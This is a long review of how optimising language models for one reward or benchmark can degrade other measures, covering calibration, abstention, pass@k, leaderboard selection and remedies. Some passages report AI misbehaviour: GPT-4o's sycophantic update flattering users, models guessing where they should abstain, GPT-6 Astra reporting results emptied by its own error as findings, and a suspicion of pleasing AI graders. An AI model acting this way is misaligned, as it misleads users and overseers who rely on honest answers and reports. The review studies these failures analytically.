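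Their own method, DCPO, trains the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence that follows only for calibration. The target for the confidence combines the result of each response with the share of right responses in its group. If five of eight responses are right and the result and share are weighted equally, the target is 0.81 for a right response and 0.31 for a wrong one. Including the group's share makes the target less erratic than using 1 or 0 alone.

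DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% with an ECE of 0.128. When the researchers removed only the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. On code, DCPO matched the right-or-wrong reward in accuracy (51.5% against 51.4%) and reduced ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

DCPO's advantage over RLCR is less certain. Both methods scored 90.2% on the 500 problems in MATH-500, with nearly identical calibration. DCPO's lead comes from competition sets such as AIME 2024, where it scored 41.6% and RLCR scored 32.8%, a difference of fewer than three of the 30 problems.

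### Questions that have no answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems with the right-or-wrong reward, then gave them unanswerable questions. They instructed the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On unanswerable word problems, one Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other models' rates fell too.

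One example question gives the average of a list of consecutive integers after one number is erased, but not where the list starts. The trained model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After this training, the same Qwen model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy stayed at 72% on MATH-500 but fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 23% to 19% on Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level problems. The drop on GSM8K is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. When half the training problems were unanswerable, a Llama model's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

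Refusals also rose to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, although the added training problems were all maths. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their tests were maths, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well. The reward also gave no credit for refusing a solvable problem that was too hard, so it mainly taught models to spot defective questions. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten training problems labelled unanswerable, and about 13% failed to meet the criteria.

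### Credit for "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. These are averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions, without access to documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
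| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank the right-or-wrong model first, even though it also made the most mistakes. It no longer abstained, and its share of right answers rose by 4.6 points while its share of wrong answers rose by 10.2. TruthRL gave two thirds fewer wrong answers than that model, but its accuracy was 5.7 points lower. When the models could consult retrieved documents, the accuracy gap was wider, with TruthRL at 44.4% and the right-or-wrong model at 52.2%.

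Wei and colleagues rank methods by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the quantity TruthRL is trained to maximize. TruthRL's lead on that score is therefore expected, and the separate rates of right and wrong answers are more informative.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same reward can make a model abstain far too often. After training on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a Qwen model abstained on 83.0% of the test questions and got 11.9% right, down from 23.0% before training. GRPO helps explain this because many groups early in training contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores above average. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer. In one setting it came to abstain on every question, so all the responses in a group had the same score and it stopped learning.

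KARL gives an abstention a reward of 1 if no response in the group is right, and otherwise counts it as an error. In a first stage, half the data uses the plain right-or-wrong reward so that the model explores what it knows. The Qwen model then got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% under TruthRL's reward. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for an error. If the penalty equals the credit for a right answer, KARL's net score is 2.1 and TruthRL's is 6.8. For a Llama model, KARL scores slightly higher, 26.0 to 23.4.

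*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several values of the credit for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions with four possible answers and an added "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1 and an error scored −1, so with a credit of $r$ the break-even confidence is $(1+r)/2$. Each cell for a model gives its percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

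| Credit | Break-even confidence | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so at a credit of −0.5 for abstaining, abstaining never beats guessing, and neither model abstained. Raising the credit from −0.25 to 0 barely changed Qwen's accuracy but made Granite almost useless. The test had only about 100 questions, but this difference is too large to be noise, so a developer can't simply copy a setting that worked for another model.

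He et al. let the user choose the threshold instead. The prompt states a required accuracy $p$, and training sets the penalty to $p/(1-p)$. An earlier attempt at this had failed because the model did not adjust to the stated target. They trace the failure to GRPO, which divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. If a group has four errors and four abstentions, the errors get −1 and the abstentions +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9.

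They removed that division and scaled down the largest penalties. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% then increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. A 30-billion-parameter model showed no such loss.

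### One try or many

Rewarding right answers may also narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Two scores show this. Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is right, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ on each try, its chance of solving it within $k$ tries is

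$$1 - (1-s)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. The model's pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models when they compared RLVR models with their starting models on maths, code and questions about images. The RLVR models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

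With that many tries, a model might reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely on code, where a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while training it to imitate a stronger model can add new ones.

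For someone who asks a question once, pass@1 is the score that matters, and the trained model is better. Pass@k matters when a program can check many attempts and keep one that works. It also matters for further training, because a problem that the model never solves provides no reward to learn from.

Several later papers dispute the conclusion that RLVR adds nothing new:

- *ProRL*, a 2025 project that trained for much longer with periodic resets, reported solutions that sampling from the starting model didn't reach.
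- *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple steps lets a model build long solutions that were absent before. Ten steps that each succeed half the time all succeed about once in 1,000 tries. At 90% each, they all succeed about 35% of the time.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) blames the fall in pass@256 on continued training on problems the model can already solve. When its experiments updated the model only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks.

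The overtraining experiment is the most useful of these because changing one part of the training reversed the loss. In ordinary training, the model also learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve before and stopped solving others, so a fall in the total solved can hide new abilities.

Other recent work supports Yue and colleagues. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which outputs a model produced, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price". Taken literally, the subtitle is too strong, since a model that improved on every problem would score higher at every $k$. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that both sides may be right about different problems. RLVR sharpens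 a model's choices on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach.

### Unequal attempts and test settings

Some reported gains and losses may come from how researchers compare models. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how many factual questions each model left unanswered, then compared accuracy only on questions that all the models in a family attempted.

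| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| The same size, after imitating a reasoning model | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| The same size, trained by reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The Qwen models attempted thousands more questions without becoming more accurate on the shared ones. A score that counted right answers over the whole test would still have risen, because even poor guesses are sometimes right. Tu and colleagues include this effect in what they call the RLVR tax, but a model trained only to imitate a reasoning model answered nearly as many questions as the one trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning isn't needed to produce it. DeepSeek-R1 did improve in both accuracy and calibration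 on the shared questions.

Tu and colleagues also retested published RLVR models under uniform settings, averaging 32 attempts per problem. Of 14 scores, eight were lower than reported and six were higher. The largest drop was on AIME 2024, where the small model Open-RS3 fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. They note that the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score on a test of that size by 3 to 5 points. The retests show how unreliable individual scores are, but not how much of each gain would survive, because they don't include the starting models.

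Test problems that a model saw in training can also distort these comparisons. Given the first 80% of a problem, Qwen2.5-32B completed it and reached the right answer 60% of the time on MATH-500, but only 3.3% of the time on AIME 2025, a newer competition. The older problems were probably in its training data. A starting model that has already seen the answers could appear able to solve almost any problem in enough tries, so comparisons of pass@k need new problems as much as comparisons of pass@1 do.

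## Evidence from released models and public leaderboards

Most of the experiments so far used small models. Released models can show whether a high score can occur in practice without a good product, though they rarely show why.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company trained the update and why its tests missed the problem.

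OpenAI trains these models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

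An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a flattering answer earns 0.25 less than a frank one under the old rewards, and each of three changes raises its relative reward by 0.1. After any one change, the flattering answer still earns 0.15 less, so training keeps making it rarer. After all three, it earns 0.05 more, so training makes it more common. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this reversal.

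Before the launch, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy. The company launched the new version because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

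The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the source of the new reward. A model trained to get more thumbs-ups should get more of them in a test, whatever else has changed. This is metric interference, as in machine translation. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, but these too mostly measure what users like at the time.

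Unlike the earlier experiments, this case has no second score that fell, because no one was tracking one. OpenAI didn't publish figures on how much more sycophantic the model had become or whether its factual accuracy had changed. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't describe a model trained with the new signal alone. The warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues makes the explanation more plausible, since a friendlier style raised error rates under controlled conditions, but that experiment used rewritten answers rather than clicks. The case shows that a model can pass a large company's benchmarks and please its test users, yet have a fault serious enough to force its withdrawal.

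### Llama 4 and the private variants

Meta released Llama 4 the same spring. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports that Meta submitted an experimental variant tuned for chat to Chatbot Arena, and that this variant differed substantially from the public model. Anyone who chose Llama 4 for its Arena rating was therefore relying on votes for a different model. The case doesn't show whether tuning for chat lowered the variant's scores on other tests.

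Meta had also tested many versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 of its unreleased variants on the main Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's vision leaderboard. Over the same three months, Google had 10 on the main Arena, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Companies didn't have to publish the ratings of the variants they dropped.

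Choosing the best of several ratings inflates the winner's rating even if all the variants are equally good. The researchers meant to demonstrate this with the two identical copies that scored 1052 and 1069. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that much noise, two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The gap is also small in practice, since a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52% of votes on the Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

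With more variants, the expected luck of the winner grows, though more and more slowly. If every variant is identical and every rating has a standard error of 11 points, the best rating is too high by the following amounts on average:

| Variants tested | Average excess in the best rating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |
| 50 | 25 points |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These can't both describe the same simulated ratings, because the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the Arena, objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000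 votes. That estimate is believable, because with 3,000 votes between evenly matched models the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high, and somewhat less if some votes are ties.

LMArena also argued that the effect fades because new users keep voting on a model after its release. Selection luck doesn't affect these new votes, so they dilute the excess from the old ones. If a model's score was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would roughly halve the excess.

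This deals well with luck, but variants can also differ in ways that voters notice. The researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. Chance would not usually produce so large a gap between equally good models, although the paper reports the extremes of the observed scores, which may exaggerate the gap. LMArena argues that any sizeable boost must come from a substantially better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. That is true only to the extent that votes measure what users need. If voters prefer a variant for its layout, it will keep its lead as new votes come in. Continued voting therefore corrects what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, but not causal Goodhart.

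The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any company could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and it had helped Cohere, where several of the paper's researchers work, test nine. But besides allowing selection among variants, private testing gives companies users' prompts. Going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts Cohere collected from 5.9% to 19.4%, and the Arena data-mix experiment suggests that such prompts are valuable for training.

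In its reply, LMArena said it planned to state that every company may test several variants. If more than 10 models had been tested in parallel, it would also mark a rating as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. Previously it had counted the 2,000 votes from the start of testing, so all of them could have been cast before the winner was chosen. The new label would have applied to Meta's 27 variants but not to a company that tested exactly ten, even though the highest rating among ten identical models with 2,000 votes each is still about 12 points too high on average.

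### How often leading models guess

In late 2026, some of the widest disagreements between measures were about what models do when they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports both accuracy and a "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, its set of factual questions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those where it abstained.

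According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model in November, but it guessed on 59% of the questions that it couldn't answer correctly. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%. In late October, the firm's report on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon and Opus 5.5 scored 60 and 59 on the firm's overall Intelligence Index, even though Opus's guessing rate was more than four times Carbon's. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Carbon ran at high effort and Opus at its maximum.

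This rate can get worse just because a model learns more. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30. Its rate is 30 wrong answers out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it had abstained on, it still gets 30 wrong, but the rate rises to 30 out of 50, or 60%. The share of all questions answered wrongly stays at 30%, and that share is a better measure of how often a model will mislead its users.

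A right-or-wrong reward would produce high accuracy together with frequent guessing, as experiments with TruthRL showed on a small model. But the published rates don't show that such a reward is the cause here, because the companies also differ in their data, model sizes and instructions about when to abstain.

### One index up, another down

GPT-6.2 Sol also gained 2 points over its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but lost 3 on the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis traced the loss to a 14-point drop on a single component, SWE-Atlas-QnA, where the new model is more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. This finding is much more useful than the index score, because the omissions matter to someone who wants a model to explain unfamiliar software, while someone who only wants code written may not notice them.

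Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Coding Agent Index, it scored 2 points higher than Sol and used a third of the tokens. In *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (2026), the Korean journalist 서 reports that OpenAI's president called the model a generational leap, and that critics took the tie as evidence against the index. The tie doesn't settle that argument, because a model can finish the same tasks with far less work without raising its score.

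GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, but by November it was level with a model that scored 57. The index had changed in the meantime, so the model itself may not have changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models were close to the maximum score, added harder office tasks and given more weight to private questions. It later revised the index again. A drop like this comes from a new scoring rule, so readers can't judge whether a model improved by comparing scores from different versions of an index.

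The same Korean report describes a government competition to develop a national AI model. Motif Technologies' Motif 3 scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, the highest of the entrants, but the judges eliminated it on their overall evaluation. Critics suspected that its developers had tuned it to benchmarks. The result is consistent with that, but Motif 3 could also have lost because the judges' other criteria measured things the index doesn't.

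A model can get very different scores on the same test depending on the software around it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The staff grade the results by hand against criteria they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

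Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work. The models may also have earned most of their marks on the easier criteria.

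One of the failures occurred in a pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these empty results as a key finding about the abilities of the models it was testing. A benchmark can miss this kind of failure because the conclusion would have been invalid even if every step of the program had worked.

In November, the next versions of both models roughly tied on Epoch's index but differed on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that such models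 may be unreliable judges.

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model did not improve at this work between September and November, while it gained 5 points on the Intelligence Index. Mowshowitz similarly reports that user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative, even though it can solve very hard problems, and suspects that the model has become good at pleasing AI graders. This is one commentator's opinion, based on the reactions of people who chose to comment.

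There are good reasons to be cautious about the 17-point difference. It is an average over only 11 tasks, so a couple of unusual results could change it a lot. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error would be 7.5 points, and a 17-point difference would only just be significant. Epoch's graders also applied one organisation's standards. The group had removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably most of the time, so the average describes the part of the job that models haven't yet taken over.

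Splitting a broad index by subject explains some disagreements without any appeal to real work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these values of the Epoch index:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Part of GPT-6 Astra's overall lead came from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. A programmer who chose by overall score would have picked it despite its lower programming score. The overall lead was also fragile. By late October, Mantell and Stewart had re-estimated Fable 5.1's overall score at 166, a change as large as the original gap between the two models.

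All these comparisons are between different models, or between versions of a product that differ in many undisclosed ways, so they show that the measures rank models differently, but not that training to improve one score lowered another.

### Why scores can rise together and still trade off

Across many models, benchmark scores are usually positively correlated, so a model that is good at maths also tends to be good at science and reading. This correlation doesn't imply that fine-tuning a model to do better on one test will help it on the others.

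Similarly, skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy are positively correlated across typists. But any one typist who is told to hurry makes more mistakes.

The same thing can happen with two benchmark scores. Let $g$ stand for a model's general ability and $s$ for how far its training favours test A over test B, and suppose that

$$A = g + s, \qquad B = g - s.$$

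If $g$ and $s$ vary independently from model to model, with standard deviations $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_s$, the correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2 - \sigma_s^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}.$$

With $\sigma_g = 10$ and $\sigma_s = 3$, the correlation is 91/109, or 0.83. It is high because models differ mainly in general ability, which raises both scores. But fine-tuning starts from one model, whose general ability may hardly change. If training on new labels increases $s$ by 3 and leaves $g$ unchanged, A rises by 3 points and B falls by 3. A developer who relied on the correlation would have expected B to rise by 2.5.

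Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that among models without chat training, those with lower perplexity usually also did better on other tasks after training on those tasks. Yet fine-tuning one of these models to follow instructions tends to improve its benchmark scores and worsen its perplexity.

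### Giving every model the same practice

Models also differ in how much their training prepares them for benchmarks. Some developers include exam-style questions in pretraining, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They distinguish it from cheating because the model never sees the actual test questions, but it can still make one model look more capable than another when the two differ only in how much they trained on the task.

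They compared 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, that had been through pretraining only. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its training budget, they fitted the formula

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used for pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models released after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

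The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on plenty of similar data.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, which used only older models, the researchers gave copies of the models extra practice. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave the copies and the originals the same further practice.

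The second experiment used HellaSwag and ARC, a school science test. The usual scoring method for both picks the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead under it. They had a large lead when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU. The newer models were better at the multiple-choice format, and memorised questions can't explain the lead because the questions were the same both times.

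The newer models' scores are still meaningful. People who use a model as released benefit from its task-specific training if their own tasks resemble that training. But a 19-point lead in school maths is poor evidence that a developer has found a better way to train models in general.

### A score table with almost one dimension

Zhang and colleagues extended equal practice to 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training data, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned copies. They ranked the models on each test and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

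Without practice, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means they agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time. With practice, the average tau rose to 0.76, or 88% agreement, and tau increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even between the two maths tests, tau was only 0.55 without practice, and it rose to 0.84 with practice.

The researchers also applied principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that together account for most of the variation in a table. The first component accounts for the most variation. Earlier studies had interpreted it as general capability and the later components as more specific skills, such as coding.

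| Models | First component, no practice | First component, equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 70% | 86% |
| Qwen family only | 74% | 93% |

After models have had equal practice, one number per model largely predicts its scores on all 24 tests. That number rises with the computing power used in pretraining. The result suggests that many disagreements between leaderboards come from uneven preparation rather than from deep differences in what models can learn.

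Each score in the practised table comes from a separate copy of the model, trained for that test alone. The copy trained for maths was never tested on reading, so nobody knows whether the training damaged its reading. Because a released model is a single copy evaluated on all the tests, the experiment is not evidence that trade-offs are rare.

A dominant component also leaves more room for trade-offs than its share of the variation suggests. In the two-score example above, general ability accounts for 92% of the variation, but fine-tuning still moved the scores in opposite directions. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, and the first component explains 86% of their variation, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about $15\sqrt{0.14}$, or 5.6 points, which is larger than the 2.1-point fall in MMLU in the opening experiment.

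The choice of models also increases the share of variation that the first component explains. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models beat tiny ones at nearly everything. Among leading models of similar size, differences in training would account for more of the variation. The researchers also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as a lack of improvement in more than a fifth of the models, and these benchmarks might have agreed less well with the rest.

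### How researchers use rankings they distrust

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight early-career computer scientists (six graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers) about how they choose models. All eight were sceptical of leaderboards, and seven knew that developers can tune models to fixed benchmarks. The paper's main finding is that they still used the rankings as a rough guide to which models are worth trying. One described a ranking as a "prior" that limits the search.

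That finding is less general than it sounds, based on the paper's counts. Five of the eight participants knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, and only three described using one to narrow down their options. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and seven tested models on their own tasks. Outside pressure to use top-ranked models came up only among the three who worked on language processing, where reviewers expect a comparison with the current best. The study interviewed eight people, recruited through one university and personal contacts, so it can show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

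All eight preferred rankings based on votes over those based on fixed tests, although five also said votes might be manipulated. Some found votes easier to interpret than test scores. One said, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%". Five wanted separate scores for different kinds of task, and some asked for error margins or hallucination rates. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use.

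## Trials of remedies

The best remedy restores the score that fell and keeps the gain developers wanted from training. If one exists, the loss was avoidable. A remedy that restores the lower score by losing part of that gain only yields a compromise between the original model and the fine-tuned one, which developers can often get by stopping training earlier.

### InstructGPT and its lost reading scores

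OpenAI ran into the problem with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors, then used reinforcement learning against a reward model built from the contractors' rankings. The reinforcement learning lowered several public benchmark scores. To repair them, the researchers mixed in updates on GPT-3's original training text, so that training maximised

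$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{pretraining text})].$$

Training used eight passages of pretraining text for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. These results are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. The prompts included several solved examples of each task.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Preference training | With pretraining text |
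|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English, BLEU | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

The repair recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's. Contractors liked the repaired model's answers about as much as the unrepaired model's, so most of the loss was avoidable. Making the KL penalty a hundred times stronger did not achieve the same result in a smaller model.

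Without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the remedy raised it only to 15.2. A model trained by imitation alone scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning probably caused little of the loss. The remedy may have made the models somewhat less truthful. The 6-point fall on TruthfulQA is larger than chance would explain, and the smallest model's score dropped from 52.4% to 28.5%. But when the large model was tested with two other prompts, its score rose with one and fell with the other.

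Ouyang and colleagues used SQuADv2 and DROP to choose $\gamma$, so the recoveries on HellaSwag and translation are more independent evidence. The reading scores also measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer scores lower. Part of their fall and recovery may come from the style of the answers. Style can't explain the changes on HellaSwag, where the model only assigns probabilities to given endings.

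### Averaging two sets of weights

A cheaper remedy needs no further training. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters (also called weights) of the original model and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned one. The averaged model has

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

If fine-tuning changed one parameter from 0.2 to 0.6, then $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 0.4.

This can help when each score changes slowly near its own peak. Suppose an old benchmark's score is $70 - 10\alpha^2$ and a new one's is $50 - 20(1-\alpha)^2$, where $\alpha$ is 0 for the original model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. The original model scores 70 and 30, and the fine-tuned model 60 and 50. Halfway between them, the scores are 67.5 and 45, so the average keeps three quarters of the gain and has only a quarter of the loss. The average is a good compromise, but it doesn't dominate the fine-tuned model, which still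 scores higher on the new benchmark. A real network's scores may not curve this way.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested averaging on a model with 3 billion parameters. In each round of training, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and learned from those a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose and then fell. The study compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes in the weights or outputs, and restricting which weights could change. All of these methods reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave better combinations of reward and retained ability than nearly all the others.

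The effect of averaging varied by layer. Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that these layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, that both kinds of task use. They therefore made a version with a separate $\alpha$ for each third and applied it to two published chat models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the win rates.

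| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| The same, averaged | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
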